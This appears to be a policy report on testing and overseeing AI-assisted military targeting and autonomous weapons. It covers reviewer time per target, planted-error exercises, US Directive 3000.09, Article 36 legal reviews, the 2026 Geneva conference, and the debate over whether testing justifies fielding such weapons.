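A system can also limit what reviewers can question. War on the Rocks (2026) describes software that filters out alternatives and presents one "best" target. Even a sceptical reviewer cannot compare that target with alternatives the software never showed. In ordinary automation bias, by contrast, a commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the recommended one.

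For these reasons, the Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* calls a late human override the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's errors. Witnesses similarly told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). An override is still the last chance to stop a strike when earlier tests have missed a fault, but its value depends heavily on the time available.

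### A thousand targets in a day

A day has 86,400 seconds. If one team reviews 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break, it has 86.4 seconds for each. Twenty teams working in parallel have 1,728 seconds, or almost 29 minutes. Real teams sleep, and targets do not arrive evenly:

| Situation | One team | Twenty teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets spread over 24 hours | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| The same, but each team works only 12 hours | 43 seconds | 14 minutes |
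| 500 of the targets arrive within three hours, with every team on duty | 22 seconds | 7 minutes |

The shortest of these times is close to the 20 seconds per name reported for Lavender, although Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such quick reviews were probably wrong. The arithmetic also assumes that all the checking happens on the day. An army that prepared its target list months earlier may have already spent hours on each entry. Its reviewers would then mainly need to find out what has changed, which reviewers reportedly failed to do in Minab.

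Targeting software produces more targets with fewer staff. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps using Maven needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Shereshevsky contrasts human analysts, who produced 100 targets a year, with an AI that produced 50 a day. One team working around the clock could spend 29 minutes on each of those 50. Even a perfect review would remove only the unlawful targets, and Shereshevsky worries that armies will attack many more lawful ones simply because they can.

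### Planting known errors

To find out how much protection a review gives at a particular pace, testers can plant known errors among the recommendations in an exercise. Reviewers must not know which ones are wrong, and the exercise must have no connection to live weapons. Suppose the teams review 500 recommendations at each of three speeds, and 50 of every 500 are wrong:

| Time per target | Wrong targets caught, of 50 | Correct targets rejected, of 450 | Precision after review |
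|---|---|---|---|
| 29 minutes | 40 | 18 | 97.7% |
| 86 seconds | 25 | 23 | 94.5% |
| 22 seconds | 10 | 27 | 91.4% |

In this invented example, precision was 90% before any review, so the fastest review adds little more than one percentage point. Real figures for this comparison are scarce. Kahn and colleagues set two time limits but do not report separate results for them, and Pearson and colleagues did not vary the pace.

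If one recommendation in ten is wrong, reviewers soon expect errors. People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, so a realistic test may need an error rate closer to one in 50. Planting 50 errors would take 2,500 recommendations, or about 60 hours of reviewing at 86 seconds each. Some errors should appear late in a long, quiet shift, when Vane's crews would have struggled to stay alert.

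Testers should also plant omissions. They could delete the box around the motorcyclist and see whether anyone notices the person in the picture. The experiment with the cadets could not measure this kind of mistake, because participants only reacted to advice they received.

Between exercises, commanders can look for warning signs in the records. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) suggests monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. If a system is right 99% of the time, the chance that 300 recommendations are all correct is about 5%, so an operator who accepts all 300 has probably approved at least one mistake. An operator who rejects almost everything may have stopped trying to understand the advice.

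The catch rate also depends on whether reviewers have evidence that could expose the error. If the system labels a bus as an army truck, reviewers may catch the mistake by looking at the picture again. If an analyst's note in another database shows that a building is now a school, the test measures whether reviewers search that database. The file may contain no sign that an old army truck now belongs to a farmer, in which case twenty teams with 29 minutes each would be as likely to approve the strike as one team with 86 seconds.

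## What governments require and what they do

In the United States, the main obligation to run these tests comes from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The White House ordered an update by 3 September 2026, but no new text appears to have come out by early December, so the January 2023 version is the latest public one.

### The duties in Directive 3000.09

The directive requires realistic developmental and operational testing of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon it covers. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which nobody designed and may appear only when a system's parts work together. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data, which an army would need if an unfamiliar civilian truck appeared during a war.

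Unless an autonomous weapon falls into an exempt category, three senior officials must also approve it twice. Before formal development, they check that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for risks to non-targets, and that a test plan exists. Before fielding, they check that the tests covered realistic conditions and possible enemy actions. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the environment, the data inputs and the way troops use the weapon.

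An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change "substantially", which the directive does not define. Smaller changes still require tests. Moving the truck munition from a desert to a snowy country might need a new review, while a rule that keeps labels for longer might need only more testing.

Two faults from earlier sections show how much these duties would catch: the classifier that mistakes civilian water tankers in the desert for army trucks, and the rule that treats a silent, descending track as a missile.

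| Duty | Would it catch the tanker fault? | Would it catch the missile rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Review before development | Unlikely, as the developer may not have collected any pictures yet | Yes, if reviewers ask how often friendly aircraft fail to reply |
| Realistic testing | Only if testers drive civilian tankers through a desert | Only if friendly aircraft make combat landings without IFF |
| Analysis of unanticipated behaviour | Possibly, through a search for groups with many errors | Unlikely, as the rule works as designed |
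| Review before fielding | Only if the test report breaks down errors by vehicle and terrain | Only if the report states the assumed failure rate |
| Monitoring and retesting | Possibly, if patrols check marked tankers on the ground | Possibly, if someone counts missing replies |

The directive specifies who must look for faults and when, but mostly lets testers decide what to look for. Its one sentence on bias commits the department to "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". It also requires data sources that the relevant staff can audit, so an auditor could discover that the desert pictures contain no civilian tankers, but only if the auditor thought to check for them.

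The directive covers written rules slightly better. It makes a senior official responsible for "concrete, testable requirements" for every non-AI part of a weapon. For example, a requirement to mislabel no more than one in 10,000 friendly landings would have ruled out the missile criteria in the replay example, which mislabelled one in 500.

The directive calls for "unintended engagements" to fall to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job, but it sets no maximum error rate. An engagement is unintended if it hits people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The loss of the Tornado clearly fits this definition, but the definition works less well when training data is mislabelled. If a commander means to attack everyone the system classifies as an operative, and the training data labelled civil defence workers as operatives, a strike on a rescue worker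 matches the commander's intention. A tester who compared the strike only with the commander's instructions would record a success, though lawyers could still object because the definition also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war allows.

### Exemptions, waivers and secrecy

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior reviews. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at objects such as missiles. A new air defence system like Patriot would probably qualify, so it could reach the troops without senior review, although it would still need realistic testing. The exemption exists because crews under missile attack may have only seconds to respond. But these weapons can also endanger jets by mistaking them for missiles, as Patriot did twice in 2003.

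The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the testing duties. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones, and urges the Pentagon to limit waivers and make the reviews transparent.

The reviews have remained largely secret. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review process for any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many weapons reviewers rejected or how often they asked for more tests. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. It knows of no report to the contrary, but says the Pentagon has never directly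 confirmed this.

### Software that only proposes targets

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook gives much more detailed advice on testing than the directive, but it is not binding. Neither document covers decision aids, so neither requires a realistic test of a tool like Lavender or Maven, even if its list of targets goes straight to the people who approve strikes. CSIS proposes classing such software as a weapon system, which would make realistic tests mandatory.

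The guidebook also excludes automatic systems without complex rules. A simple weapon with one badly chosen threshold would still fall under the directive, but its testers would have to find test methods in other sources.

Ethical principles are hard to test even for weapons that both documents cover. In 2023 the directive required officials to turn the principles into testable requirements. More than two years later, the guidebook still listed ethics among 13 specific challenges for testers, which suggests they had no settled standard to test against. Without one, a contractor that cut the false alarm rate for desert tankers from 80% to 60% could truthfully report that it had taken deliberate steps to minimise bias.

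A broader Pentagon policy called Responsible AI, meant to build the department's ethical principles into all its AI, does apply to decision-support software. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the results in October 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, and the uses that auditors examined included automatic target recognition. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, also mentions a counter-camouflage project and cites officials as saying that AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

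The auditors found that the office in charge of Responsible AI had trouble with collaboration and lacked the workforce it needed. They recommended that it define the roles in its coordinating forum and how often the forum meets. These findings are about management, so they are only weak evidence about bias in any one target-recognition model, but they suggest that a tester who found a bias might struggle to find someone responsible for dealing with it.

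### Faster fielding and fewer overseers

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy prioritizes speed. GAO reports that it calls for an "AI first" force, sets new timelines and directs the department to measure how new AI tools affect its missions. The strategy's effect on bias depends on what officials measure. If they count proposed targets, a team can raise its count by lowering the score threshold, which usually also lowers precision.

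The strategy also redefines Responsible AI to include using models without suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses. It makes a model's "objectivity" a main criterion for buying it. A buyer could test objectivity in many ways, and a model that gives balanced political answers may still mistake a tanker for an army truck.

An earlier GAO audit gives reason to doubt that testing is the main cause of delay. In June 2025 GAO found that 79 major weapons programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first usable version, compared with 10 years for 82 programmes in 2019. Programmes often blame delays on problems found in testing, but GAO said in *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) that tests often merely reveal that the original plans were unrealistic. It recommended bringing testers in early and testing in repeated cycles. Pentagon policies for the two purchasing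 routes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked these practices. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

Early testing is particularly useful against biased data. A tester who sees the data collection plan can ask for pictures of civilian tankers in the desert before anyone trains the model. If testers find the gap only in the final trials, the developer has to collect new pictures, retrain the model and repeat earlier tests.

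The Pentagon has been cutting the office that oversees operational testing. GAO reports that in a May 2025 memo, the defence secretary told the office to cut civilian staff and drop any functions that were redundant or not required by statute. A second memo, in November 2025, called for less oversight of testing across the department. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the following year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The directive still relies on this office to judge whether tests were realistic enough and to decide which data to collect once a weapon is in use.

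The White House's June 2026 memorandum ordered faster adoption of AI but also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Some of these methods may be classified. The White House defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those "outside intended operating conditions". Taken literally, that would require testers to try the truck munition in snow even if nobody planned to use it there.

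In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write the directive's existing reviews into law and add criteria for testing. According to Liang, it would require weapons to record the data and logic behind each target selection, and the Pentagon to keep a database of failures and near misses. Such a database could have helped with Patriot, whose errors in exercises were never incorporated into crews' training. But the draft would give the operational test office more work while its budget is shrinking. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

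The pressure for speed will probably grow. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new headquarters for drones and robots is due to start work by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap uncrewed systems. The mission statement does not mention testing, although the directive would still apply to the weapons the headquarters buys.

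### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the Protocol to review any new weapon they study, develop, acquire or adopt, and to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The rule also covers new "means or methods" of warfare, which some lawyers take to include targeting software. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding.

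A reviewer first asks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as with blinding lasers for states that have accepted that ban. The reviewer then asks whether troops can direct it at a specific military objective, because a weapon that cannot distinguish targets from civilians is indiscriminate. The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse, and may approve it only under certain conditions.

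The legal review of a learned model depends on the test report. The truck munition's precision was 98% on a test range with many targets but 31% on the road. A lawyer who saw only the first figure might approve the munition for any road, while one who saw both might restrict it to areas without civilian traffic. Legal training does not help a reviewer discover that the testers used the wrong mix of vehicles.

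Software also changes after its review. If engineers retrain the classifier every month, the lawyers must decide which versions count as new weapons. They could approve the first version on condition that each update passes the same tests, but any fault those tests can't detect would go unnoticed in every update.

Britain has joined the Protocol, so it is legally required to conduct these reviews. Military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre in Shrivenham carry them out at several points in a weapon's development. The ministry published a description of the process in 2016 but does not routinely publish the reviews.

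British policy on AI also covers more than weapons. The ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires those in charge of AI systems to reduce the risk of unintended bias when a system enters service and when it changes or is put to another use. It also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, turned the policy's principles into instructions for AI projects across the ministry. A British version of Maven would therefore have to deal with bias even though it is not a weapon. But the 2022 policy, like Directive 3000.09, sets no maximum error rate, so British testers also have to work out how much bias is acceptable.

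### The 2026 review conference

Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal. At their review conference in Geneva in November 2026, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

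The UN arms conference did not open treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The delegates instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without settling its content or legal status. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) adds that experts will keep working on the text until 2028 and then recommend whether it should be legally binding.

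Until then, each country will decide for itself how to test autonomous weapons. An exporter could sell the truck munition to a buyer that has no desert test range and no lawyers who can interpret a test report. If the buyer has joined the Protocol, it must do its own legal review, but it may have only the manufacturer's figures.

### Whether testing is enough

The United States holds that enough testing can justify fielding a weapon. A Pentagon official told the trade publication Breaking Defense that the 2023 directive sets requirements but prohibits no particular weapon. Supporters compare autonomous weapons with the people they would replace, who misread the children in Kunar and the convoy in Uruzgan. Suppose soldiers wrongly hit five of every 100 vehicles they attack at night, and a munition wrongly hits two. Refusing to use the munition would then mean three more wrong strikes in every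 100.

That argument is convincing only if testers measured both rates under the same conditions and those conditions last. The munition's errors may also be harder to contain. Twenty crews are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same night, but 1,000 copies of a classifier will all misclassify a new civilian flatbed in the same way, and none will detect the error.

Others stress that delay also causes deaths. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, when the Pentagon tried to speed up its defences against drones, a spokesperson said its task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a later memo aimed at lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.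 Opponents are also moving ahead with autonomous weapons. Just Security describes a Russian loitering munition, the V2U, that can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator.

Extra testing is worth the delay if it is expected to save more lives than the delay loses. Suppose drones kill ten soldiers a month at a base, and a new defence would halve that number. Delaying the defence by six months for extra testing would lead to 30 more deaths. If the defence has a bad default that would shoot down one friendly two-seat jet a month for five years, finding that fault would save 120 lives. In this example, testing is worth the delay if the chance of finding such a fault is above 30 in 120, or 25%.

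In practice, an army would probably notice the fault after losing one or two of its own jets, so testing would save far fewer than 120 lives. A fault that kills civilians in enemy territory could go unnoticed for much longer, because the attacker may never learn who was in the truck. The case for testing before fielding is therefore stronger for the truck munition than for the base's defences. Commanders can reduce the harm from delay by running the quickest tests first, such as replays of recorded landings. Until the slower tests are finished, they can limit the new defence to areas where no friendly aircraft fly.

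Campaigners for a treaty argue that some weapons should be illegal whatever their test results. Human Rights Watch calls for a treaty with both prohibitions and regulations, and the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Part of their case is that testers can't measure how often a system correctly identifies fighters without uniforms if nobody reliably knows who the fighters are. Better evidence could in principle resolve that objection, but not the moral objection that a machine should never decide to kill a person, which would apply even to a weapon that made no mistakes.

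The argument about evidence is strong for weapons that target people and weaker for those that target radars or warships, whose status is easier to establish. But a ban on targeting people would not have protected the crew of the Tornado, because the Patriot's computer had classified their jet as a missile. Such a ban would also be hard to enforce. A drone like the Altius counts as semi-autonomous only because of how people use it, and an inspector who examined one could not tell whether its owner would keep using it that way in a war.
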